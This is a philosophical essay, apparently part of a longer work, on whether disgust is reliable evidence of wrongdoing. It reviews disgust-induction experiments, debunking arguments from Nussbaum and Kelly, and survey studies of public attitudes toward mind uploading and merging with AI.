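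Disgust might affect moral judgment only when it comes through the mouth or nose. Landy and Goodwin had found larger effects for tastes and smells, but the largest of these came from a single experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz in 2011. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and those who had the bitter drink judged more harshly by over one standard deviation. In 2020, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in eleven studies with 1,137 participants (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). Each person swallowed the drink in one gulp and judged characters such as a man who cooks and eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes. People rated the bitter drink an average of 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness. But those who drank it rated the acts 70.7 out of 100 for wrongness, compared with 68.9 among those who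 drank water and 71.3 among those who drank punch.

Among participants who had not guessed anything about the purpose of the experiment, the bitter drink did lead to harsher judgments than water (72.4 against 67.9). But fruit punch, which is not disgusting, led to nearly the same score as the bitter drink (72.2). If the difference is real, it probably comes from drinking something with a flavour.

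Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, combined 101 studies and put the effect of disgust on moral judgments and attitudes at 0.40, several times Landy and Goodwin's estimate. This larger estimate tells us little about what a moment of disgust does to a judgment, because they included only published studies, 49 of the 101 were correlational, and the effects were stronger for disgust sensitivity, a lasting trait, than for disgust that people felt at the time. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral severity. But easily disgusted people may be severe for other reasons. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports four studies in which sensitivity to many other feelings also predicted moral judgments, and disgust sensitivity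 predicted judgments that had nothing to do with morality.

In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 36 students in Guangzhou judge the same stories three times, two weeks apart, with an open bottle of strawberry essence, fishy essence or water in front of them. The students condemned cruelty more with the fishy smell than with the strawberry, but the smell made no difference to their judgments of impure acts such as drinking urine. This counts against moral foundations theory, which ties disgust to purity and so predicts the largest effect on judgments of impure acts. It fits a rival theory, which predicts that in adults a bad smell will mainly affect judgments of cruelty. But the study had few participants, and the difference could reflect strawberry making people lenient, so the result does little to change the overall picture.

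### A feeling like fatigue

Even the successful experiments may not show that disgust can create a moral belief, although some writers treat them as evidence that it can. In one of Wheatley and Haidt's stories, a student representative chooses discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. This is unobjectionable, but its average wrongness rating rose from 2.7 to 14 out of 100 when the story contained the hypnotic word. The philosopher Joshua May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, points out that both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so people in both groups on the whole thought the student had done nothing wrong. May accepts that disgust may slightly change how severe a judgment is, but he sees no good evidence that it turns approval into condemnation.

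He compares this influence to that of fatigue. In one set of experiments, people judged wrongdoing slightly less severely when the stories were printed in an easy-to-read font. Legibility also affects judgments about geography. People accepted an average of 8.36 statements such as "Lima is in Peru" when the words were clearly visible and 8.09 when they were faint. This effect does not show that legibility is part of how people understand geography.

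May explains the comparison with a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous, between competence, what a person understands, and performance, how she uses that understanding on a given occasion. A tired speaker may make a grammatical slip although she knows the rule, and this performance error reveals nothing about her grasp of grammar. May argues against Kass that factors belonging to people's moral understanding should make a large difference to their judgments. Intent to harm clearly does. In an experiment by Fiery Cushman, participants judged a story about a woman welding with a partner. When the story was changed so that she wanted to burn his hand and believed she would, the average verdict moved from one end of the scale almost to the other. Disgust shifts verdicts slightly at most. May concludes that disgust is probably an outside influence, like tiredness, and that a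 feeling that plays no part in people's moral understanding can't be a form of moral wisdom.

May's argument works well against the view that disgust from any source shapes moral belief. It is weaker against Kass, who was talking about repugnance at cloning itself. The experiments show that incidental disgust, such as disgust at a foul smell, has little effect on moral judgment. But people may ignore the smell because they know it is unrelated to what they are judging, just as a judge at a piano competition may ignore a radio in the next room and still score the pianist by sound. May also needs to show that disgust at the act itself has little effect, and for this he relies mostly on the lack of good evidence for a larger one.

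### Trouble for both sides

If May is right about disgust in general, that is a problem for Kass, who treats repugnance as evidence that something is wrong. If people feel disgust at cloning because they judge it to be wrong, their disgust shows only what they already believe.

If disgust has only tiny effects on moral judgment, that also weakens his critics' usual argument, which is that people condemn a practice because it disgusts them, that disgust is unreliable, and that we should therefore discount the condemnation. There would be hardly anything to discount. The philosopher Daniel Kelly, a prominent critic of disgust, has written that it "can have dramatic effects" on moral judgment. But in the largest of the samples that Ghelfi and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation was about 14 points, so Landy and Goodwin's average effect would come to about a point and a half on the 100-point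 scale. Someone who rated uploading at 80 for wrongness while feeling sick would rate it at about 78 after the nausea passed, and critics would still have to explain why that second rating is mistaken.

May thinks his argument combines well with the view that disgust is morally unreliable. They work together against someone who offers disgust as a reason, since it is a bad reason whether or not it influences anyone. But they work less well together against ordinary people who reject a practice, because the less disgust influences their verdict, the less its unreliability matters.

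Both positions would be easier to defend if disgust at the act itself, unlike a smell in the room, strongly influenced people's judgments. Kass could then say that disgust helps people recognize wrongs, and his critics could say that it distorts their judgment. The evidence is mostly correlational, and it conflicts. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a 2015 review, describes studies by Haidt and others of acts that are disgusting or disrespectful but apparently harmless, such as having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. People's negative feelings predicted their moral judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. Edward Royzman and colleagues found the opposite when they asked about spitting into a napkin at a dinner party. People's beliefs about whether the act had affected somebody badly predicted their judgments better than their disgust did. In another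 of their studies, a character could prevent serious harm only by committing incest, and judgments about what she should do followed beliefs about which choice would cause less harm.

People can also be disgusted by an act without condemning it. Fileva cites research by Haidt and colleagues in which liberals were as likely as conservatives to feel disgust at sex between siblings but did not judge it wrong.

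### Julie and Mark

Haidt's most famous story is about this kind of incest. Julie and Mark, who are brother and sister, are travelling together in France during a university holiday. One night in a cabin near the beach they decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide never to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer.

Most people who hear the story immediately say that what happened was wrong. In the experiments that McConnell and Kennett describe, many stand by this judgment even after the interviewer has answered their reasons, for example by pointing to the contraception when they mention birth defects. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that the judgment comes from a quick feeling, with reasoning added afterwards to defend it.

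May grants that a judgment isn't suspect merely because people can't explain it. English speakers can tell that Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, though few can say why. They rely on rules they learned without noticing, and moral judgments may work the same way. Dumbfounding also doesn't show that disgust causes the judgments. May notes that the interviewers neither induced disgust nor measured it directly, and asked only how much the acts "bothered" people.

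Royzman and colleagues later questioned whether most of these people were dumbfounded. They found that many participants did not believe the story's claim that the sex would do Julie and Mark no harm, and thought it might still damage the relationship or cause regret later. These doubts were sensible, since real siblings could not know beforehand that it would end well. Others thought incest was wrong whatever its consequences, which an interviewer who asks only about harm would not count as a reason. Both groups had understood the story and had reasons for their verdict.

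This matters for any study of attitudes to uploading. A questionnaire can state that the schoolteacher survives the operation and is happy in her new body. A man who reads this may still call the operation wrong because he thinks that she is dead, yet seem to object only out of disgust.

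## The case that disgust tracks contamination and outsiders

Some of Kass's critics argue that people feel disgust at the wrong things. Their case does not depend on how strongly disgust affects moral judgment. It can be stated as a debunking argument with two premises.

1. People feel disgust in response to signs of contamination or foreignness.
2. Whether something shows these signs has no bearing on whether it is wrong.
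3. So disgust at a possible future is no evidence against it.

Disgust could still be evidence of wrongdoing even if it responds to signs of contamination that are morally unimportant in themselves, because those signs might turn up mainly where something is wrong. A rash may be harmless, but a doctor can learn from it because rashes often accompany harmful diseases. For disgust to be evidence, people only have to feel it more often at wrongs than at harmless things. The critics therefore have to show that people don't, at least among practices of the kind in dispute.

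### The wish not to be an animal

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, builds on Rozin's research. In one of his experiments, people sniffed a smell of decay from two vials that held the same substance. They usually liked the smell when they believed it came from cheese, and were repelled by it when they believed it came from faeces. Nussbaum concludes that disgust contains a thought about what the object is. She agrees with Rozin that the thought is of contamination by a reminder of our animal nature, and adds that the reminder is in particular of our tendency to decay. Tears are the one bodily secretion that doesn't disgust people, presumably because they seem uniquely human. Strength and speed are animal qualities too, but they don't suggest decay, and nobody finds them disgusting.

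Nussbaum argues that because people cannot escape their own bodies, they project what disgusts them about those bodies, such as smell and decay, onto other groups. She calls these groups a "buffer zone" between the dominant group and its own animality. Children do this when they fold paper "cootie-catchers" and pretend to pick bugs off an unpopular classmate. Adults have done it to Jews, women, gay men and the Indian castes whose work was cleaning latrines. Hitler compared a Jew to a maggot in a rotting body. Supporters of Amendment 2, a 1992 Colorado measure against legal protections for gay people, circulated pamphlets claiming that gay men ate faeces and drank human blood.

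Nussbaum objects to the harm these people suffer and to the wish behind the disgust, to be a kind of being that nobody is. She adds that disgust often fails to appear where it would be useful. Racism, sexism and greed have done great damage in societies that found them normal or even admirable. Her examples, like Caplan's, are a selection and cannot establish how often disgust goes wrong. But they include errors in both directions, which the debunking argument requires.

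She also asks Kass where disgust gets its authority. It can't come from culture, since Kass thinks the culture is corrupt and wants disgust to correct it. If the authority comes from evolution, it is hard to see why it should be moral. If God or a purposeful nature gave us disgust as a warning, Kass needs an argument that could persuade citizens who don't share his religion. Kass might answer that people trusted their eyes long before anyone understood optics. That is fair, but people could check what they saw by walking up and touching it, and Kass has not described a comparable check on disgust.

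In Nussbaum's theory, disgust expresses a wish to be immortal and not an animal. Oddly, the people who most share that wish would then be those who want to be uploaded. Moravec, who called the body "mere jelly", sounds more disgusted than Kass does. The theory could explain why some people long to leave the body behind, but it does little to explain why others recoil from the idea.

### A poor fit

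Daniel Kelly, in *Cast in a Bad Light or Reflected in a Dark Mirror?*, also distrusts disgust, but his argument doesn't assume a hidden wish. He calls disgust a "kludge", an engineer's word for a clumsy assembly of parts. In his account, it formed when a mechanism that protected our ancestors from poisonous food merged with one that protected them from parasites and disease. Any trigger now produces the whole response: the gaping face, the nausea, the urge to withdraw, and the sense that the thing will taint whatever it touches. Part of the response can therefore be useless against the threat that triggered it. Nausea helps someone who has swallowed poison but doesn't protect her from an infection she might catch from a handrail, and there is no use in treating a food that merely upsets the stomach as if it could contaminate other things.

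Kelly thinks disgust later acquired social functions, and people came to feel it toward those who broke norms or belonged to other ethnic groups. The whole disgust response carried over, so someone who has only broken a rule or is merely foreign also seems dirty, and others avoid them as if the dirt could spread.

Kelly also says that disgust is triggered too easily. Missing a real pathogen could be fatal, while skipping a harmless meal does little harm, so natural selection would have favoured people who were disgusted too often. *An Overprotective Nose?* compares the resulting mistakes to a fire alarm that goes off when somebody is cooking. Suppose the alarm never misses a fire, but sounds for burnt toast ninety-nine times for every fire. The chance of a fire when it sounds is then one in a hundred, which is a good reason to check the kitchen but a poor reason to leave the building. Nobody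 knows the corresponding ratio for disgust at new technologies, but if Kelly is right, false alarms should be common.

Kelly mainly argues that people project disgustingness onto things, much as a film projector throws colours onto a white wall. He imagines one man who read *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat industry, at an impressionable age and now finds meat revolting, and another who loves steak. Neither is mistaken, because there is no fact about whether steak is really disgusting.

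Kelly concedes in a note that the debunking argument has a limit. A projector can throw a blue image onto a screen that is already the same blue, so knowing that the image is blue doesn't show that the screen isn't. Likewise, uploading could be wrong even if people's minds supply all of its disgustingness. Kelly can conclude at most that disgust is not evidence of whether uploading is wrong. He draws that conclusion in his book *Yuck!*, calling repugnance "simply irrelevant to moral justification" (quoted in Fischer, *Disgust as Heuristic*).

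### What happens with outsiders

If disgust helps to police group boundaries, easily disgusted people should be more hostile to outsiders, including harmless ones. In 2009 Yoel Inbar and colleagues tested this with attitudes to gay people. They used an earlier finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they think it is wrong. Participants read about a man whose action had the side effect of encouraging gay men to kiss in public. More easily disgusted participants were more likely to say he had encouraged it intentionally, although most participants did not say that doing so was wrong. The pattern did not appear when the kissing couples were heterosexual. In a second study, easily disgusted people also showed more negative automatic associations with gay people on a timed sorting test.

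These measures are indirect, which helps when people hide their prejudices but leaves room for other explanations. *Testing the Disgust-Based Mechanism of Homonegative Attitudes* notes that gay people have long been called "unclean" and linked with diseases such as AIDS. The results may therefore reflect what participants had heard about gay men as much as any evolved response to outsiders.

In 2017 Lene Aarøe, Michael Bang Petersen and Kevin Arceneaux reported that easily disgusted people in nationally representative samples from the United States and Denmark were more opposed to immigration. *Body odour disgust sensitivity is associated with xenophobia* reports a similar link in nine countries on five continents. *How does disgust regulate social rejection?*, a short review, also links disgust to prejudice against obese people. Obesity isn't contagious, so if disgust explains that prejudice,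 the disgust looks like one of Kelly's false alarms.

Easily disgusted people also condemn many other things more harshly, and *Distrust As a Disease Avoidance Strategy* reports that they trust people in general less. In one of its studies, however, people more motivated to avoid pathogens viewed immigrants more negatively than this general distrust could explain. Something about immigrants in particular seems to matter, but psychologists disagree about what.

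Strangers may have been more likely to carry unfamiliar germs, a proposal that *Pathogen Threat and In-group Cooperation* traces to Fincher and Thornhill. Another proposal is that newcomers may not follow local customs that help keep disease away, such as ways of washing and preparing food. In *Pathogens and Immigrants*, Kusche and Barker (2019) argue that if harmless people set off the response at all, the likely cue is unfamiliarity or a departure from what is typical. In that case, education and public rhetoric can change who sets it off by changing who seems familiar. In 2018, Florian van Leeuwen and Petersen argued that the system exists to avoid infected individuals and does not target out-groups as such.

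These explanations have different consequences for the debunking argument. If an unfamiliar face is enough to set off disgust, the disgust has no moral significance, and the argument is at its strongest. If people are defending customs, their disgust is a response to norm-breaking, which only sometimes matters morally, so critics would have to examine the norm before dismissing the disgust. Someone disgusted by a surgeon's unwashed hands and someone disgusted by a neighbour's cooking may both be defending a norm of hygiene, but only the first norm is worth defending.

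In some earlier experiments, people became more negative about immigrants after reminders of disease, so the COVID-19 pandemic should have made people more xenophobic. *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports no such increase. Participants' average sensitivity to pathogen disgust also hardly changed, staying between 4.68 and 4.77 across the waves of the survey, compared with 4.82 in a similar sample from the same country a decade earlier. This counts against the idea that worry about infection quickly turns into hostility to foreigners. It is weaker evidence about disgust, because disgust sensitivity didn't rise and so couldn't have raised xenophobia.

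The studies show that easily disgusted people tend to be more hostile to several harmless groups, but not that disgust responds only to germs and strangers. If disgust also often responds to real wrongs, the debunking argument fails.

### Whether anger would survive the same argument

Fischer reports that defenders of disgust often complain that the case against it would discredit every other emotion too. Anger also has false alarms. Seneca admitted to being angry when a host gave him a poor seat at dinner. People are also often calm about great wrongs, as most slaveholders were about slavery, and they sympathize more easily with those who are near and similar to them. Kelly unintentionally supplies another example when he says that the human ability to detect minds is also easily triggered. People mistake a windblown leaf for an animal, but nobody concludes from this that we should stop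 believing in other people's minds.

Nussbaum replies that anger contains the thought that somebody has done a wrong or a harm, and other people can check this. They may find that the damage never happened, that someone else did it, or that the dinner seat wasn't as important as Seneca felt it was. If Seneca was right on every point, his friends have reason to be angry too. She contrasts this with trying to persuade someone that bats are disgusting. One can mention the wet mouth and the rodent-like body, but if the listener doesn't find those disgusting, there is nothing more to say. Clark and Fessler, who defend moral disgust, report a related charge from the psychologists Russell and Giner-Sorolla that disgust is an "unreasoning" emotion, less flexible than anger.

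Nussbaum's reply is good, but it changes the reason for distrusting disgust. The reason is now that disgust involves no claim that others can check, rather than that it has a suspect evolutionary history, which anger largely shares. The son who believes that the surgeon killed his mother is making such a claim. It may be false and is hard to settle, but he can give reasons for it to a stranger who feels nothing. The reply therefore defends his horror as well as anger, and casts doubt only on his disgust.

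Rozin's vial experiment complicates her contrast between anger and disgust. People's disgust at a smell changed with what they believed they were smelling, so disgust does respond to some information, though apparently not to information about risk. The son's disgust at the new body might also depend on whether he thinks of it as his mother or as a machine that copied her.

### Disgust at cruelty and hypocrisy

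Some defenders of disgust accept that it often goes wrong but think it is a fitting response to some things. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, whom Nussbaum discusses, says that disgust is "essential to perceiving and condemning cruelty". He would let courts use it to help decide which murderers are the worst, and he thinks progressives should use it for their own causes. One could teach people to be disgusted by racism, for example.

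Nussbaum answers that crowds have often enjoyed cruelty, and that nobody needs disgust to learn that murder is wrong. She also thinks disgust makes people want to get away from wrongdoers rather than correct the wrong. She daydreams about moving to Finland when American politics disgusts her, but wants to protest when it angers her. This is only one person's experience, and shunning is sometimes useful. A village that refuses to deal with a swindler may protect itself better than one that only shouts at him.

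The philosopher Alexandra Plakias makes a more precise proposal, that moral disgust responds to social contagion, meaning conduct that others are likely to copy. Fischer sets out this proposal and criticises it. Cheating is an obvious example, since people who see others get away with it are tempted to cheat too. Victor Kumar has similarly defended disgust at cheating and dishonesty. If they are right, the idea of a taint that spreads reflects how bad conduct actually spreads, rather than being a leftover from avoiding germs.

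Fischer doubts that disgust closely tracks how readily a behavior spreads. Waiters hide tips from the tax office and employees take stationery home, and these habits spread without disgusting anyone. He also cites Armin Meiwes, a German who killed and ate a man who had volunteered. The case disgusts nearly everybody, but few people would have copied it even if they had not found it disgusting. The risk of imitation is also only a small part of what makes a brutal killing wrong, yet the disgust is intense.

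Even if Plakias were right, her theory would give Kass little support. She accepts that conduct can spread without being bad, as happiness does, and that whether an act is immoral "is a question for normative ethics, and not for moral psychology". Enhancement and uploading may well be contagious in her sense. If uploaded accountants could work far faster, others would feel some pressure to upload too. But literacy also spread partly because people who couldn't read fell behind. We have to decide whether uploading is bad before we can say that disgust at its spread is fitting, so the disgust cannot help us decide.

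Teaching people to feel disgust only at the right things may also be harder than Kahan hopes. Scientific American's *Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable* agrees that disgust at hypocrites and cheats is appropriate, but doubts that people can reshape their disgust. It describes medical students who became less disgusted by touching cold bodies in the dissecting room, but whose disgust at touching warm, recently dead bodies did not change. The article recommends controlling the reaction instead, with rules such as "If I see blood, I'll stay calm and relaxed." Researchers have tested such rules on physical disgust, such as disgust at bodily fluids, but not yet on moral disgust.

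### When reasons and disgust agree

Fischer's own theory gives disgust a modest role as a rule of thumb. People conclude that something is wrong when it is disgusting and "we wouldn't do" it. The "we" is a community, and disgust is a useful guide only if there are good reasons for its norms. People don't need to know the reasons, since others may have thought them through, but they lose their justification if they look long enough and find none.

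Fischer imagines a man named Steve, who is disgusted by gay sex and then finds that neither he nor his community has a good argument against it. The same happens with pornography, open relationships and several other sexual practices. By the time Steve hears of people who have sex dressed as animals, he should no longer trust his disgust about sex. But Steve is also disgusted by dog fighting and factory farming, and he easily finds good reasons for those judgments. When he is then disgusted by slaughter on a family farm that treats its animals kindly and can't say why, Fischer thinks Steve may keep trusting his disgust for a while.

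This is a sensible way to treat a fallible guide, and it responds to the demand for a track record, a demand Kass ignored. But it is unclear which record is relevant to uploading. Fischer suspects that disgust has done badly with new technology, but uploading is also a way of dealing with a dying person and of copying someone, and disgust might have a better record in one of these areas than in another. Fischer's rule would also stop applying once enough people in a community chose to upload, because it would no longer be true that "we wouldn't do" it.

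If the reasons against a practice are good enough, the origin of the disgust does not matter. A woman who hates dog fighting because dogs suffer can keep her objection even if Kelly's theory is right. The origin matters when disgust is the only support for a verdict, and it can also matter when disgust has affected the search for reasons. In court, the supporters of Amendment 2 talked about "special rights" and dangers to society, while the other side's lawyers brought up the pamphlets. Weak arguments easily persuade people who already want to condemn something, so a better check is whether the argument also convinces people who feel no disgust.

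### Machines carry no germs

A data centre does not rot, bleed or infect anyone, so disgust at the idea of one governing people would be as clearly a false alarm as refusing juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach. The debunking argument would then apply fully, unless the feeling is something other than disgust.

Under Nussbaum's theory, as under Rozin's, people have no reason to be disgusted by a machine. But the anthropologist Mary Douglas held that things seem impure when they violate accepted categories, as an uploaded schoolteacher does by being neither plainly a person nor plainly a machine. Nussbaum rejects this as a theory of disgust because dolphins, which are mammals that live in the sea, don't disgust people, while corpses are disgusting without being anomalous. In an interview with Smallwood in *Back Talk*, she described the politics of disgust as an aversion to being sullied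 by something "degrading or foreign". An AI is foreign, but it is harder to say how it would sully anyone.

Merging with machines is the best candidate for real disgust. Nussbaum, following the philosopher David Kim, thinks disgust is about something crossing from the world into the self, through the skin or nose as well as the mouth. A cable in the brain does this. However, Goldin (2026) writes in *Human Nature and the Transhuman* that an artificial heart does not make people fear that their descendants will no longer be human, but a brain with a wireless link to an AI does. This fits Nussbaum's account badly, because putting in a heart is at least as bloody and the device also sits deep inside the body. If Goldin is right about how people react, though he offers no survey, they are objecting to what happens to the person's thinking and not to a foreign object under the skin.

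Kelly's list of components suggests a way to tell whether a particular reaction is disgust. Suppose the schoolteacher, in her new body, visits her son and sits in his armchair. If he scrubs the chair after she leaves, or feels sick when he has to sit in it, he is treating her as a contaminant. That is disgust, and he has no good reason for it. But he might sit down without a thought and still believe that something terrible had happened to his mother. In that case, a critic who explained disgust as a defense against parasites would not have explained his reaction.

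The charge that disgust tracks outsiders is separate from the charge that it tracks contamination, because a being can seem foreign without seeming dirty. Goldin defends the philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed that people imagine their altered descendants and treat revulsion as a sign of what they stand to lose. Repugnance at existing groups often comes from unjust social arrangements, but Goldin asks, "How can there be social bias against what does not exist?" Such bias is possible because people imagine the future with the prejudices they already have. Opponents of interracial marriage, for example, were repelled by the thought of grandchildren who had not been born. Goldin himself doubts that gut reactions to such futures are reliable.

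## Who is repelled by enhancement, uploading and merger

Kass judged the public's repugnance at cloning by what he heard people say, and Goldin gave only his own impression of what frightens people about linking a brain to an AI. Since 2018 psychologists have asked people directly about uploading, brain implants and merging with AI. Their results suggest that disgust at these things is less common than either side of the debate assumes, and that the people who object are not the ones who worry most about germs.

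### A scientist uploads himself

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants in total. The studies used a short story based on Moravec's operation, but without a surgeon. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that enter his brain and replace his neurons one at a time, while a computer copies what each neuron does. When the machines finish, they shut down and his body falls limp to the floor. He wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal", and the researchers averaged the answers into a single score.

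Before reading the story, participants filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which includes a measure of purity, the moral concern that bodies, minds or souls should not be degraded. They rated, for example, how far they agreed that chastity is an important virtue. They also filled in a questionnaire about their interest in science fiction. In all four studies, one of Americans and three of Finns, people who scored higher on purity condemned the scientist more, and those more interested in science fiction condemned him less.

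Most of the other traits mattered little. Religious Americans condemned the scientist more, but among the Finns religiosity made no difference once the researchers took moral views into account. Accounting for interest in science fiction also removed a difference between Finnish men and women. Skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes had no effect, and neither did broad personality traits.

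In the last two studies, which included the Three Domain Disgust Scale, people who found the sexual items more disgusting condemned the scientist more. Pathogen disgust did not predict condemnation in the study that reports results for all three kinds of disgust. In the American study, neither did participants' aversion to germs or their sense of how easily they catch diseases. These results are a problem for critics who regard repugnance at uploading as a misfiring defence against infection, because if they were right, the people most disturbed by mould and open sores should also be the most disturbed by the upload.

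The role of sexual disgust is harder to explain. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that both reactions may be responses to treating a person as an object, since one item on the scale is about learning that someone you dislike has sexual fantasies about you. Other items are about watching pornography and taking a stranger home for sex. As with the scale's moral items, someone with traditional views might rate these as very disgusting without feeling sick, so the scale may measure a moral outlook as well as an emotion.

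### How little the traits explain

In the final study, of 303 Finnish students, the researchers estimated how purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction were each related to approval of the scientist when the other two were held constant. All the scales ran from 1 to 7. Each extra point on purity went with 0.14 points less approval, each extra point on sexual disgust with 0.17 points less, and each extra point on interest in science fiction with 0.21 points more.

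If two students had the same scores for purity and science fiction, but one gave every sexual item the lowest possible rating and the other the highest, the analysis would predict approval scores about one point apart. Few people are at either extreme, so the usual difference would be smaller. Together the three traits explained 9 per cent of the variation in approval. In the two earlier Finnish studies, analyses that also included traits such as concern about harm explained about a third. That is high for research of this kind, but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

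### Not many people were disgusted

Laakasuo and colleagues also asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions felt, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The average was 2.9 in the American study and 2.7 in one of the Finnish studies. Answers varied quite widely, so a minority probably felt strong disgust, but the typical participant felt rather little.

People didn't condemn the scientist much either. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) gave the story to 1,007 English-speaking adults. Their approval averaged about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint.

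Kass treats general horror as evidence, but neither disgust nor condemnation was general in these samples. The ratings also weaken his critics' case, because their evidence about disgust doesn't apply to people who condemn uploading without feeling much disgust.

Both averages probably overstate how acceptable the general public would find uploading. The participants were volunteers, and nearly two thirds of the 1,007 were atheists or agnostics. The story also presents uploading favorably. It doesn't describe an open skull, and it states that the scientist wakes up, which is what the schoolteacher's son doubts about his mother. The disgust question also didn't cover horror or eeriness, either of which could be common where disgust is rare.

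In the version that the 1,007 participants read, the scientist, Henry Willington, tries the procedure on himself because he does not want to wait for the permits that human experiments require. A participant who agreed that "the scientist should be punished for what he did" might have had no objection to uploading and thought only that Willington should have waited.

### Changing the story

To find out what people were objecting to, Laakasuo and colleagues varied the story. They recruited 160 visitors at a public library in Espoo, near Helsinki, and randomly gave each one of four versions, in which the scientist's mind ended up in a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The researchers expected people to be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee, but found no detectable difference. They concluded that people object to moving the mind, regardless of what it is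 moved into.

That conclusion is too strong for the size of the study. Only about 40 people read each version. With groups that small, a comparison of two versions has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of around 0.6 standard deviations, which is three times what psychologists usually call small, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The study makes it unlikely that people find an upload to a chimpanzee vastly worse than an upload to an android, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

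A further 221 visitors read a version in which the scientist swallows the machines in a capsule, so nobody could be reacting to the needle. Some read that his heart kept beating after his brain activity stopped, and others read that his heart stopped too. Some also read a description of how he felt afterwards. Neither the heartbeat nor the description had a detectable effect. Each comparison had about 110 people per group, so this study could detect smaller differences, though it might still have missed one of 0.3 standard deviations.

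The scientist's brain activity stopped in both versions, so anyone who thinks that a person dies with the brain would have counted him as dead in both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people don't care whether he dies. It shows at most that a beating heart makes little difference to them. A better test would ask participants whether they think the man in the computer is the same man, and then check whether those who say no are the ones who condemn him.

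Laakasuo and colleagues report that participants who condemned suicide approved of the upload more, which they take as further evidence that people did not regard the upload as a death. However, all four statements in their questionnaire defend suicide in some circumstances ("People should have the right to take their own lives" is one), and they say that higher scores mean more approval of suicide. If that description is right, they have the result backwards, and participants who were more willing to accept suicide approved of the upload more. Those participants may have seen a resemblance between the two, or may merely believe that people should be free to decide what to do with their own lives. The link also weakened once the researchers took other moral views into account.

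Beliefs about death do seem to matter. Among the 1,007, approval averaged 4.58 for people who thought the mind ends with the body, 4.21 for those who were unsure and 3.91 for those who believed in some kind of afterlife. Someone who thinks a soul leaves the body at death has reason to doubt that it ends up in a computer. Laakasuo and colleagues also found slightly less approval among people who felt their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things. They had not planned these analyses, and believers differ from non-believers in many other ways. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if some of the objection is horror at what has happened to the scientist.

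### The manipulative approve

*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same 1,007 people, reports which of them approved of the scientist. Some AI safety researchers had worried that a callous person might be the first to upload and would use the resulting powers against everyone else. Before collecting data, Laakasuo and colleagues therefore registered a prediction that people with psychopathic tendencies would approve more. The link was weak, and it disappeared when they simplified their statistical model. They then tested Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative outlook measured with statements such as "Most people can be manipulated", and found that Machiavellian people did approve more.

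Machiavellianism was only weakly linked to approval. The correlation was 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 3 per cent. Sexual disgust correlated with approval at −0.32 (about 10 per cent) and pathogen disgust at −0.08 (less than 1 per cent). The researchers turned to Machiavellianism only after their prediction about psychopathy had failed, so someone should replicate the finding before anyone relies on it.

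They conclude that antisocial people might be especially likely to adopt uploading, which goes beyond what they measured. Participants judged a stranger's decision, and only one of the nine questions, about how appealing the decision was, came close to asking whether they would want to do the same.

Opposition to uploading is most common among people who are easily disgusted by sex, but that gives a critic of repugnance only a weak reason to dismiss it. Kass could answer that approval is most common among people who like to manipulate others, so it deserves no more respect. If the critic's argument is good, so is Kass's, and together they discredit almost everyone's opinion about uploading. The critic could point out that the correlation with sexual disgust is larger, but it accounts for only a tenth of the variation.

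The American study tested whether supporters of uploading are simply more rational, partly because many of them belong to online communities devoted to rational thinking. People who enjoyed analytical thinking disapproved of uploading less, but the link disappeared when the researchers took purity into account.

Anyone who makes either dismissal also ignores people's reasons. A selfish man may support a vaccination programme only to avoid catching measles, and the programme may still be a good idea. Similarly, some Machiavellians may approve of uploading because they hope it will give them power over others. We would learn something from that about what to fear from them, but not whether a person survives uploading.

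### Implants and merging with AI

A brain implant is probably closer to people's own lives than uploading is. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 Americans, matched to the country in sex, age and political affiliation, covering 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant rated the acceptability of 12 of them from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and ticked any descriptions that applied, such as "It is risky" or "It is unnatural". Each average therefore comes from roughly 70 people. Four of the 100 items concern merger or a kind of copying.

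| Use of AI | Average acceptability | Unnatural | Risky | Benefits someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with AI to regain lost physical abilities | 4.36 | 44% | 38% | 63% |
| Physically merging with AI to enhance one's cognition | 2.70 | 64% | 57% | 28% |
| Creating an AI version of oneself to interact with others after death | 2.42 | 92% | 30% | 20% |
| Physically merging a pet with AI to enhance its intelligence | 1.77 | 87% | 63% | 10% |

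People found merging with AI to become smarter about as unacceptable as letting an AI make hiring decisions without human review, which scored 2.73. They found merging to recover from an injury or illness mildly acceptable. Because the purpose mattered this much, the results suggest, though only tentatively, that people were not reacting only to the joining of flesh and machine. Some participants may have pictured a robotic arm when asked about recovery and a wire in the brain when asked about intelligence.

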